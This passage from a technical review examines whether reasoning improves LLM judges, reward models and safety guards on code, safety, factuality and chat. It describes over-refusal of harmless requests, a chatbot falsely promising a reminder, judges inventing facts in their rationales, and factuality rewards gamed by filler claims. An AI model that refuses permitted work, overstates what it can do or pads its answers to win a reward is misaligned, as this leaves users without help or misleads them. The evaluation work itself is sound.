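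*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates these qualities. Its roughly 8,900 pairs span eight programming languages and cover correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability with maintainability. Existing reward models were weak on everything except correctness. Paul and colleagues argue that scalar scorers trained on varied code preferences can detect fine differences in quality that text-generating judges often miss. This argument favors the kind of scorer they trained themselves, but it fits the earlier finding that writing an explanation first narrows the range of a judge's scores.

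None of these studies compared the same judge with and without reasoning on both correctness and maintainability, so there is no good evidence that reasoning helps equally with both. Reasoning should help when the judge can derive the answer, for example by counting a loop's iterations to compare speed. It may help with readability only if the prompt includes the project's conventions.

A good result on one quality is also weak evidence of a good result on the other. One group of criteria in the study by Gerek and colleagues covers unrelated edits, weakened tests and unnecessary changes to public interfaces, all of which matter to a maintainer. Scores on those criteria alone ranked a passing patch above a failing one only 58% of the time, compared with 76% to 77% for each of the other three groups. A judge that gives one overall verdict may rate a patch as correct because it is tidy, so it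 is safer to ask about tidiness and correctness separately.

### When to run the code instead

If the program is self-contained and has good tests, the developer should run them and use the results to judge correctness. Even the best judge on CodeJudgeBench was wrong on 18% of the code-generation pairs. If there are no tests, the developer can still check the syntax or try to load the program, which takes almost no effort.

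When the code can be run but has no tests, a reasoning judge can suggest inputs on which the two programs might differ. Both programs then run on those inputs in a sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, and the judge decides which output fits the specification. For `largest`, the judge would only need to suggest the empty list. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes AutoCodeArena, a benchmark that uses a simpler version of this idea. It runs the programs in a sandbox and shows the judge their output.

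Reading the code remains the main option when setting up the project would take too much work, or when the code is only a fragment. A judge is also useful after the tests pass, to look for requirements the tests didn't cover and changes nobody asked for.

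## Judging responses to harmful requests, and refusals

A safety judge can err by rating a response that assists with something dangerous above one that declines, or by rating a refusal of a harmless request above an answer to it. A model trained on these verdicts learns to help with dangerous requests from the first error and to refuse ordinary questions from the second.

A single accuracy figure can hide a judge's bias toward or against refusals. In RewardBench's Safety section, the refusal is the better response in 490 pairs and the answer is better in 250. A judge that always picked the refusal would score 66%. A judge that was right on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second would score 83%, even though it preferred a needless refusal in 100 pairs.

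### Two requests that need a policy

In one invented request, a user asks, "How much ibuprofen can I give a child who weighs 15 kilograms?" In another, a user writes, "My old roommate moved out owing me $400. Can you find her new address?" Neither sounds alarming. In both cases, response A helps, and response B declines and suggests where else to ask.

| Request | Developer's rule | Better response |
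|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | General assistant: give the doses printed on over-the-counter medicines | A |
| Ibuprofen | Clinic's booking assistant: send all dosing questions to a nurse | B |
| Address | General assistant: do not locate private people | B |
| Address | Search tool for debt-recovery lawyers: public records are allowed | A |

A judge that reasons can check the dose against what it knows, or notice that the roommate is a private person and that the story about the debt may be false. But it can't work out which rule the developer adopted, as with the tattoo-gun request in RewardBench 2.

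Reasoning has the best chance of helping with safety verdicts that need no special rule. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" sounds violent but is harmless under almost any policy, and a judge that interprets the question correctly can see this. Similarly, a response may open with a refusal and then supply the harmful details anyway, which a judge can discover by reading to the end.

### Rubrics against reasoning

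The Qwen3 experiment by Jayarao and colleagues also tested two ways of telling a direct judge what the labellers wanted. One added a rubric to the prompt, and the other added seven labelled example pairs. These are the accuracies on RewardBench Safety, in percent:

| Model | Direct | With reasoning | With a rubric | With seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.77 | 48.11 | 43.99 | 57.97 |
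| 1.7B | 71.59 | 71.69 | 84.46 | 79.80 |
| 4B | 84.19 | 87.70 | 95.34 | 91.69 |

For the two larger models, the rubric added 11 to 13 points, while reasoning added 3.5 at most. The rubric also took less computation, about 1.25 times the direct judge's, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times for reasoning. The seven examples outperformed reasoning at every model size but took seven to nine times the computation.

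With a rubric, the 0.6B model scored almost 4 points below the direct judge on safety, contrary to Jayarao and colleagues' claim that rubrics achieve higher accuracy across model sizes. Formatting may explain some of the drop, since the share of outputs without a usable verdict rose from 2.77% to 5.81%. The model may also be too small to apply a rubric.

The larger problem is that each rubric states whether the right behaviour is to refuse or to respond. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each of the five subsets of the Safety section, and the one for dangerous requests begins by stating that "the correct behavior is to refuse". Most of these pairs contain a refusal and an answer, so the rubric comes close to giving away the label. A judge in real use doesn't get this help, because nobody has sorted the requests into harmful and harmless beforehand.

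The 95.34% therefore measures how well a 4B model applies a decision that someone else has already made. A fairer test would give the judge one policy for all five subsets and let it decide which part applies. Reasoning might help with that decision, but the study reports no result for a rubric and reasoning together. Its results show that a small judge lacks information about the policy, and that reasoning doesn't make up for the missing information.

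### The case for reasoning

Earlier work gave good reason to expect more from reasoning. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked language models to pick the better response in 438 comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models were more accurate when they wrote out a chain of thought first. The researchers then used a reasoning judge, with a written principle in each prompt, to produce training labels for harmlessness. The judge's probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, and training worked better when the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

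Mahan and colleagues reported that a judge trained to reason scored 91.0% on safety, while a comparison judge scored 81.8%, although the two also differed in training.

More recent evidence comes mostly from guards. A guard is a model that labels a single prompt or response as safe or unsafe, usually so that a system can block the unsafe ones. Guards differ from reward models because they classify one text instead of ranking two, and many only look at the user's prompt. But they face the same two errors. A false alarm leads to a needless refusal, and a miss lets harm through. Most studies of guards report F1, which counts both:

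F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

*GuardReasoner* (2025) made an influential case for guards that reason. Its 8B guard scored 81.22% on detecting harmful responses, 2.55 points above the best of the other open guards. Those guards had different training data and base models, so the lead doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

### Guards trained with and without reasoning

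Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran the missing control by training Llama 3.2 1B with and without reasoning on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, each of which has a rationale and a label. One version was trained to write the rationale and then the label, and the other to write only the label. The average F1 over harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Each figure is a mean of three training runs that varied by 0.4 points or less, so a gain of 1 or 2 points would probably have shown up.

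According to Na, the guard decides before it starts to reason. When the guard wrote several rationales for the same input and took a majority vote, the verdict changed only 5% of the time. This is weak evidence, because a guard that reasoned correctly every time would be just as stable. A probe of the guard's internal activations provides stronger evidence, as it found a confidence in "harmful" of about 0.67 both early in the rationale and at the verdict. Both tests used small guards trained to imitate written rationales, and a model trained to reason at length might behave differently.

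A less controlled comparison on responses gave a similar result. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a 2B guard that outputs only a label averaged 77.31 on harmful responses, compared with 76.56 for a 3B guard that reasons.

False alarms deserve a separate look because most users ask for nothing harmful. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared reasoning and direct verdicts in several families of models. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, unlike in Na's test. One possible reason is that Na trained a separate model for each mode, while Chegini and colleagues compared the modes when running the models. Their 8B guard, trained on the GuardReasoner data, gave these results with reasoning on, in percent:

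| Test set | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items caught | Harmful items caught if at most 1% of harmless ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 6.7 | 88.4 | 27.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 24.8 | 95.2 | 19.0 |
| WildGuard (responses) | 9.3 | 55.0 | 6.1 |
| XSTest (responses) | 17.9 | 97.4 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average of nine sets | 15.3 | 76.9 | 13.8 |

A service that flagged 15.3% of harmless messages would turn away 153,000 out of every million. The real number would probably be lower, since test sets contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, but a developer would still want to raise the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1% (last column), the guard catches 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning on and 40.0% with reasoning off.

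This happens because reasoning makes a judge's scores less spread out, as described earlier. A direct guard gives many doubtful cases a score between 0.3 and 0.7, so raising the threshold stops it from flagging them. After reasoning, most scores are near 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one example, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the rationale. No threshold can separate that mistake from a correct verdict with the same score.

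The problem extends beyond guards trained on written rationales. QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, caught 30.6% of harmful items at the 1% rate with reasoning off and 16.8% with it on, and reasoning lowered its results on all nine sets. Telling it to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain raised its result on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct verdicts still did better overall. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better, though Chegini and colleagues showed this on a different task, detecting answers that the source documents don't support.

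This matters when a developer uses safety scores to filter training data, to block responses, or directly as rewards, but it matters little for a pairwise judge that only has to pick the better response.

### Reasoning once the policy is in the prompt

The guard models above learned what counts as harmful during training. Newer ones take the policy in the prompt, so researchers can test whether reasoning helps a model apply it.

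*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested how well Qwen3 4B and its thinking version judge safety under lists of rules, with and without those rules in the prompt. Thinking did not make up for missing rules: without them, F1 fell below 6% for both models because they called nearly everything safe.

With the rules present, thinking doubled F1 on DynaBench, a hard test with about 14 rules per case, from 26.9% to 55.1%. Accuracy on the same test rose only from 63.05% to 65.01%. If both measures come from the same counts, they show how the errors changed. Rearranging the definition of F1 gives

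caught = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

as a share of all cases. The direct guard caught violations in 6.8% of cases and the thinking guard in 21.5%, an increase of nearly 15 cases in every 100. Since total errors fell by only 2 in 100, false alarms must have risen by almost 13. Thinking mostly made the guard stricter. A developer who considers a missed violation much worse than a false alarm would welcome that, but one who weighs them equally has gained very little.

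Thinking made the guard's verdicts depend more on the rules it was given. Li and colleagues took cases that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so that the right verdict became "safe". The direct version changed its verdict in 64% of these cases and the thinking version in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. When the researchers shuffled the list of rules, the thinking version gave the same verdict 89% of the time and the direct version 80%. These results are better evidence of a real benefit than the F1 score, because a guard can't achieve them just by becoming stricter.

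Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained one small model, based on Gemma 4, to judge user prompts against a list of policies with reasoning either off or on:

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, with many harmless prompts that sound alarming (F1, %) | 87.3 | 91.7 |
| SorryBench, a set of harmful requests (F1, %) | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| Average of five standard safety sets (F1, %) | 89.8 | 90.0 |
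| Policies absent from training (F1, %) | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| Seconds per prompt | 2.6 | 11.6 |

Reasoning seems to have made the guard more lenient. The guard did better where false alarms are the main risk and worse where nearly everything is harmful, so its average performance barely changed. The 1.6-point gain on new policies is more encouraging. It came mainly from hard cases, where three other models had disagreed about whether a prompt broke a policy. On these, reasoning raised the Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points in the early stages of training. It made little difference on easy cases.

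The same study tested a mode in which the model chose to reason only on cases it judged difficult. Near the end of training, reasoning changed 23% of its verdicts on those cases from wrong to right and 17% from right to wrong. Some of those changes are due to chance, since two direct verdicts on the same prompt can also differ. By reasoning only on those cases, the model matched the 88.2% it scored on new policies when it always reasoned.

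More reasoning does not reliably improve judgments. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open guard model from OpenAI, at three reasoning-effort settings. Its average on the standard sets fell from 91.2 at low effort to 90.6 at medium and 82.8 at high, while its output grew from about 200 tokens to 1,600. A drop this steep may be partly due to unfinished answers.

Two earlier studies also trained guard models that can judge with or without reasoning first. In *DynaGuard* (2025), F1 differed by only 1.3% between the two modes. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) is more favourable to reasoning. It found that training with reasoning helped guard models adapt to custom policies, though longer rationales added little. Reasoning took 171% longer than a direct verdict, but only 35% longer when rationales were limited to one sentence.

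### Thinking before responding is a different task

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested models that respond to requests, not models that judge responses. They measured how often each of four open-weight reasoning models complied with 2,500 harmful prompts and refused 2,885 harmless ones. They used guards only to label the responses.

Turning thinking on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where outcomes changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied more often, including with harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often, including harmless requests.

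The outcome also seemed to be set early in the models' thinking. A probe of the first thinking token predicted whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. When the researchers kept the first fifth of the thinking and varied the rest, the outcome usually stayed the same. Sentences that appeared to signal a change of decision had no significant effect on the response 71% to 92% of the time.

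These results don't show whether a judge should reason, because a responding model has to predict where its answer would lead, while a judge can check the finished response for harmful content. In the same study, a training method called ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with a deliberately difficult set of harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. A judge used to evaluate or train such a model has to catch both errors, because one that catches only harmful compliance would treat this change as purely an improvement.

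### Testing a safety judge

The first step is to write the policy. It should specify which requests to refuse, which to answer, when to help partially, and how to choose between two refusals. It should cover every kind of request in one document, without indicating which kind the judge is looking at. Two people can then apply it separately to about 50 pairs. If they often disagree, the policy needs more work before anyone tests a judge with it.

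Next, the developer builds two sets of pairs, one in which the refusal should win and one in which the answer should. The second set needs plenty of harmless requests that sound alarming. The developer also includes a few pairs in which both responses are refusals but one gives away harmful details. These pairs will show whether the judge's verdict depends on the whole response or only on whether it opens with an apology.

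The judge then runs on both sets with the policy in the prompt, first with reasoning off and then with it on. A run without the policy is useful for comparison, but it can't settle the choice. These invented results show why the two sets have to stay separate:

| Pairs | Number | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal should win | 300 | 24 | 6 | +6.0 |
| Answer should win | 300 | 7 | 22 | −5.0 |
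| All | 600 | 31 | 28 | +0.5 |

Reasoning has made this judge stricter, although its overall effect appears to be close to zero. McNemar's statistic is 10.8 for the first set and 7.8 for the second, both well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. If the developer wants a stricter judge, changing the wording of the policy may achieve the same thing with less computation. Reasoning is worth the extra computation when it reduces one error without increasing the other, or when the error it reduces is much more harmful than the one it increases.

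The developer can easily run two more checks. One is to delete the rule that decides a pair, as Li and colleagues did, and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the judge is probably applying its own norms rather than the policy, even if its rationale often mentions the policy. The other applies if a threshold on the judge's score will decide what to block. In that case, the developer should compare the judge with and without reasoning at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the product, because a gain in average accuracy may not hold at that rate.

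## Judging factual accuracy without outside sources

A judge without a search engine or documents can check a factual claim only against the rest of the text and the facts stored in its weights. Reasoning helps with both. The judge can notice that two dates conflict, and it can sometimes recall a stored fact that it would miss when answering directly. But reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and the judge may instead invent one and base its verdict on it.

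### One response, claim by claim

Suppose a user asks about Mary Engle Pennington, an American chemist who worked on refrigerating food, and gets this invented response:

> Pennington was born in 1872. She received her doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 1895, at the age of 25, and died in 1952. The National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted her in 2019, 67 years after her death, and she accepted the award in person.

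| Claim | True? | Can reasoning settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1872 | Yes | Only if the model has stored the date |
| Doctorate from Pennsylvania in 1895 | Yes | Only if the model has stored the fact |
| Aged 25 at the time | No | Yes, if the dates are right: they make her 22 or 23 |
| Died in 1952 | Yes | Only if the model has stored the date |
| Inducted in 2019 | No, in 2018 | Only if the model has stored the date |
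| 67 years after her death | No | The subtraction is right, but it starts from a wrong year |
| Accepted the award in person | No | Yes: she could not have done so after her death |

Arithmetic shows that the age conflicts with the two dates, but not which of the three is wrong. That may be enough to judge a preference pair, because the response must contain at least one error, which counts against it if the other response has no such conflict. The last claim is even easier to reject. No date of death is needed, because a person born in 1872 would have been at least 146 in 2019.

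The wrong induction date is harder to catch because nothing else in the response conflicts with it. The "67 years" even matches it, so a judge that checked only for consistency might treat the date as confirmed.

Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash this question. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018 with it. The rationale only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not run. When the researchers replaced the rationale with filler of about the same length, the model still answered 2018. Reasoning can therefore help with a claim like this one even when the rationale contains no evidence for it.

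To judge a long response this way, the judge first lists the claims and identifies those it can check using the text alone, by doing the arithmetic and looking for contradictions. It then turns each remaining claim into a question, such as "When did the Hall of Fame induct Pennington?", and answers it in a separate call that doesn't include the response, so that the response's date can't influence the answer. The judge must be allowed to answer "I don't know", because otherwise it will guess.

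Counting true claims is a poor way to compare two responses. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a training reward based on the numbers of supported and total claims, and found that it rose as responses included more "filler", or true but irrelevant claims. For every method that gave long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained filler. The judge should drop irrelevant claims before comparing responses.

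How often recall fails depends on the model and the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in their test, but without thinking could not reliably recall 26–34% of them. With thinking, this fell to 11–12%. Thinking helped most with obscure facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited fifth of pages and 11.3 points for the most-visited fifth. A large judge may therefore gain more from reasoning about a minor chemist than about Einstein. A small judge may not have stored anything about the chemist, and no judge has stored events that happened after its training.

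### The tuning fork

The medical question mentioned earlier is a multiple-choice item from JudgeBench's Knowledge section about testing a patient's sense of vibration. Reasoning led the judge that Zhang and colleagues used to pick the wrong response. Response A gives option I, which involves a 128 Hz tuning fork. Response B gives option D, and JudgeBench labels B the better response.

The direct judge picked B. It explained that B was more detailed, went through every option and gave the single answer the user wanted. It also wrote that options D, G and I were all correct, though the question had only one right answer. Its verdict was right, but largely because of how B was presented.

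The reasoning judge argued that a question about vibration sense must refer to the 128 Hz fork, so the answer must be option I. It criticised response B for not explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz, and picked response A. Clinicians do normally use a 128 Hz fork for this test, so the judge seems to have recalled a true fact but drawn the wrong conclusion about which option was the expected answer.

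How often this happens is hard to tell, because even the study's 308 Knowledge pairs are too few to detect a small effect. If reasoning changed 62 of the verdicts, about a fifth, the number it corrected and the number it spoiled would have to differ by about 16, a gain or loss of about 5 percentage points of accuracy, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The section also mixes two kinds of question. Its items come from 14 college subjects, including physics, chemistry and law, and have up to ten answer options. Some need only recall, such as which vitamin prevents scurvy. Others need a stored fact and then a calculation, such as how much heat it takes to warm 200 grams of water by 30 °C:

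200 g × 30 °C × 4.18 J per gram per °C = 25,080 J

A judge that remembers water's specific heat, 4.18 J/g°C, can use reasoning to do the multiplication and find the response that gets it wrong. If it uses 2.1, roughly the figure for ice, it will multiply correctly but get 12,600 J, and may reject the right answer. Law questions are similar because the judge has to recall a rule before applying it to the case.

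An average over all 308 pairs can therefore hide a gain on items with calculations and a loss on items without them. The MMLU results from Sprague and colleagues, described earlier, split the same way. A developer whose test set mixes the two kinds of items should report results for each separately.

### RewardBench 2's Factuality section

In the Factuality section of RewardBench 2, a judge must pick the one accurate response out of four. Malik and colleagues took some of the inaccurate responses from ordinary model outputs and produced others by telling a model to include subtle errors. Their scores for some leading judges are below, in percent, with maths scores for comparison.

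| Judge | Type | Factuality | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Language-model judge | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar scorer | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language-model judge | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar scorer | 81.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language-model judge | 73.3 | 75.0 |
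| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar scorer | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language-model judge | 67.4 | 85.2 |

Malik and colleagues don't separate direct judges from reasoning judges, but both Gemini models think by default. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Skywork's newer scorer by 12 points on maths but loses to it by 9 on factuality, although the scorer has only 8 billion parameters and writes no reasoning. This fits the idea that reasoning helps more with calculation than with recall, but the evidence is weak because the two models differ in almost every other way. The two Skywork scorers are both built on Llama 3.1 8B but differ by almost 15 points, so training can matter more than the type of judge.

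The labels raise another doubt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped to set them, yet it scored only 73.3% when it was tested on the same responses. Its judgment of a response's accuracy must depend heavily on how it is asked. A scorer might also do well by detecting signs that a response was written under instructions to include errors, without knowing which facts are wrong.

These scores date from 2025, and the best judges of late 2026 probably score higher. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database with results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated, so it can still distinguish between them.

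Factuality scores seem to predict how useful a reward model is. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, and scores on the benchmark's factuality section correlated with the results more strongly than scores on any other section. The benchmark correlated relatively weakly with PopQA, a test of factual recall. A judge that can find planted errors in long responses may not be as good at choosing between short factual answers.

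### Training decides whether reasoning adds false facts

Developers disagree about whether reasoning makes models invent more facts. DeepSeek reported that its R1 model did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than o1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, explain the conflict by how developers trained each model. Some models first imitate long worked examples and then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Others get only one of these stages. The table gives accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set, for the non-reasoning version and then the reasoning one:

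| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both stages | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Both stages | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
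| Qwen3-14B | Examples only | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had both stages improved on both tests, while the others mostly got worse. Only Qwen3-32B was tested with its reasoning both off and on, so for the other models the effect of reasoning can't be separated from the effect of the extra training. For example, a model that lost facts in training would answer worse even with its reasoning off.

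These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but the results may still help explain why judges gained so little on knowledge questions. According to Yao and colleagues, the Qwen3 models with fewer than 32 billion parameters learned to reason only from examples. Zhang and colleagues based their findings about knowledge questions on three such models, so a judge trained in both stages might gain more. Their side experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scores 16 points below its base model on TriviaQA.

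Few studies have tested this directly in judges, and none seems to have trained the same model in these different ways and then compared how well each version judges factual claims with and without reasoning.

Removing false facts from a rationale helps only a little. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's rationales against the web, then estimated how accurate the model would be if it used only rationales that recalled facts and got all of them right. Accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on their harder set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on their easier set. Most of the wrong answers on the harder set would remain, because a rationale can be free of errors and still lack the fact the question asks for.

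### What a reference answer adds

If the judge lacks a fact, someone can put it in the prompt. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much this helps. They collected 1,200 responses to 200 questions, most of them about business and finance, and three analysts marked each response as correct or incorrect. Language models then graded the responses in three conditions: with no reference answer, with an answer the judge had written itself, and with an answer written or corrected by a person. The judges could reason before grading in all three, and each grade was a majority vote of five runs. These are the agreement scores with the analysts, where 1 is perfect:

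| Judge | Questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | Those it answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | All | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Those it answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | All | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | Those it answered wrongly | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

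The margins of error range from 0.04 to 0.12. The scores seem to be corrected for chance, since a judge that guessed would agree with the analysts about half the time.

A judge that writes its own answer before judging has more room to reason but gains no new information. On questions the judge had answered wrongly, writing its own answer first raised its agreement with the analysts by 0.03 to 0.13, while seeing a human-written answer raised it by 0.46 to 0.51. The small Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with model-written references.

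The study probably somewhat overstates how much reference answers help, because the analysts could see the same answers when they marked the responses. Many of the questions also require calculation, so the gain doesn't come only from supplying missing facts.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares giving a judge relevant background knowledge with giving it a reference answer. On 500 pairs, a judge with neither had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect items) of 0.645. Background knowledge raised this to 0.852, and a reference answer raised it to 0.919. The reference answer has an advantage because a correct response repeats it, so the judge only has to notice the match. With the reference answer, the judge wrongly flagged 4.4% of the correct items, which implies that it caught about 88% of the incorrect ones, since (95.6 + 88.2) / 2 = 91.9.

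A reference can do harm when many different responses would be acceptable. If a reference biography of Pennington leaves out her doctorate, the judge may mark a true statement about the doctorate as an error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that judges of summaries flagged more correct sentences when they had a reference, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of its two scoring methods.

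The reference answer also has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One of the 15 gave the area of a triangle as zero when it was 3.

Jayarao and colleagues gave their direct Qwen3 judges references written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4B judge gained 10 points on Chat Hard and almost 9 on Reasoning, about half of what it gained from thinking. The smallest judge lost 7 points on Chat. RewardBench has no factual section, so these results don't show how well a machine-written reference makes up for missing facts.

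Even a correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deals with failures in which a judge grades by its own knowledge instead. To test for this, a developer can replace a few references with false ones and tell the judge to grade strictly by the reference. If the verdicts don't change, the judge isn't using the reference.

When nobody has written a reference answer, a search engine or a set of retrieved documents can supply the missing facts. The judge then has to compare texts instead of relying on memory.

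### Invented support and shared mistakes

A judge that lacks a fact may still write a confident rationale. Some invented support is easy to notice, such as a mention of looking something up when the judge has no search tool. Gekhman and colleagues often found search plans in rationales even though they had disabled search. Exact dates, page numbers and study names are harder to assess because they look the same whether the model recalled them or made them up. Running the judge several times can help identify invented details. If it gives 2018 in one run and 2021 in the next, it probably hasn't stored the date, though a date that stays the same could still be wrong.

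Repetition inside a single rationale is much weaker evidence. Yao and colleagues describe "flaw repetition", in which a model makes several attempts that differ in wording but follow the same faulty idea, so three rounds of "let me double-check" may amount to one check. They also describe models whose final answer doesn't match their reasoning. A judge with this problem would find the error in response B but pick B anyway.

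Detail can also make a false answer more persuasive. In the padding test by Jayarao and colleagues, the 4B judge kept its original verdict on Chat Hard pairs only 59.5% of the time with thinking off and 71.9% with thinking on. It was much steadier on Reasoning pairs. A developer can run the same test by adding true, irrelevant details to responses known to be false.

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and accuracy alone won't show this. For example, it might correctly reject the Pennington biography but give a false reason, "she was born in 1880". *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests judges on deliberately incomplete records, therefore scores each finding by the reason the judge gives. Checking the reasons given for a few dozen factual pairs would show whether a judge's verdicts rest on correct facts or mostly on style.

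A panel of judges protects against errors less than it appears to, because models trained on similar text can learn the same falsehoods. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a test that uses rubrics to grade answers about health. Three language models from other developers gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Mistakes in the labels could cause some of this overlap, since a wrong label counts every correct verdict as an error.

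Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of pairs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If half of each judge's errors come from a false belief that all three share, this rises to about 10%, and a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence that the judges are right. A developer can look for shared false beliefs by asking each judge the underlying question without showing it the responses. If the judges all give the same wrong answer, the developer might correct the error by supplying a reference answer, but not by taking another vote.

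## Judging open-ended chat and style

When people choose between two chatbot responses, their choice reflects whether each response does what the user asked, whether it is correct, and whether they like its tone, length and formatting. Reasoning is most likely to help with the first two, which a judge can often check.

In one RewardBench pair, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. Response A explains that a language model has no concept of response time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. Response B cheerfully promises to send the reminder. B looks more obedient and is friendlier, but its promise is false unless the chatbot has a timer. RewardBench labels A as better.

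In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this pair to 21 language-model judges and seven people. Ten judges chose A and 11 chose B, while the people split 3 to 4. All 21 judges rated B better at following the instruction, and 20 rated it better grounded, so most of them seem to have taken the promise at face value.

### Easy and hard chat pairs

Suppose a user asks for three ways to cook an egg, in one sentence. Response A is "You can boil, fry or poach it." Response B is a neatly formatted guide to five methods, with timings. B breaks both parts of the instruction, though it looks more thorough and useful. A reasoning judge can write down the two requirements, count the methods and sentences, and choose A.

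In many of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, the worse response looks better at first. In the ordinary Chat section, the response that looks better usually is better, so the reward model makes few mistakes that reasoning could correct.

Jayarao and colleagues compared thinking with other ways of helping their 4B judge. These are its accuracies on the two sections, in percent:

| Help for the 4B judge | Chat | Chat Hard |
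|---|---|---|
| None | 95.11 | 60.09 |
| Rubric | 93.16 | 68.86 |
| Seven labelled examples | 94.27 | 69.41 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 95.11 | 70.34 |
| Thinking | 96.09 | 78.78 |

Thinking beat a rubric on Chat Hard, although the rubric had won by a wide margin on safety. This is probably because the user's request in Chat Hard already contains the rule that decides which response is better, so the judge mainly has to apply it carefully. Thinking removed 47% of the direct judge's errors on Chat Hard but only 20% on Chat, so having fewer errors to fix doesn't fully explain the smaller gain on Chat.

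Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 judged which response was better for some of Chat Hard's prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

### Padding, crowds and famous names

A judge with good taste shouldn't change its verdict because of an irrelevant remark. Jayarao and colleagues tested this on 1,000 samples from RewardBench by changing something that should not matter and measuring how often the 4B judge's verdict stayed the same. The table gives that share in percent, with thinking off and then on:

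| Change | Chat | Chat Hard | Average of sections tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 95.25 → 95.25 | 72.81 → 80.04 | 83.36 → 91.27 |
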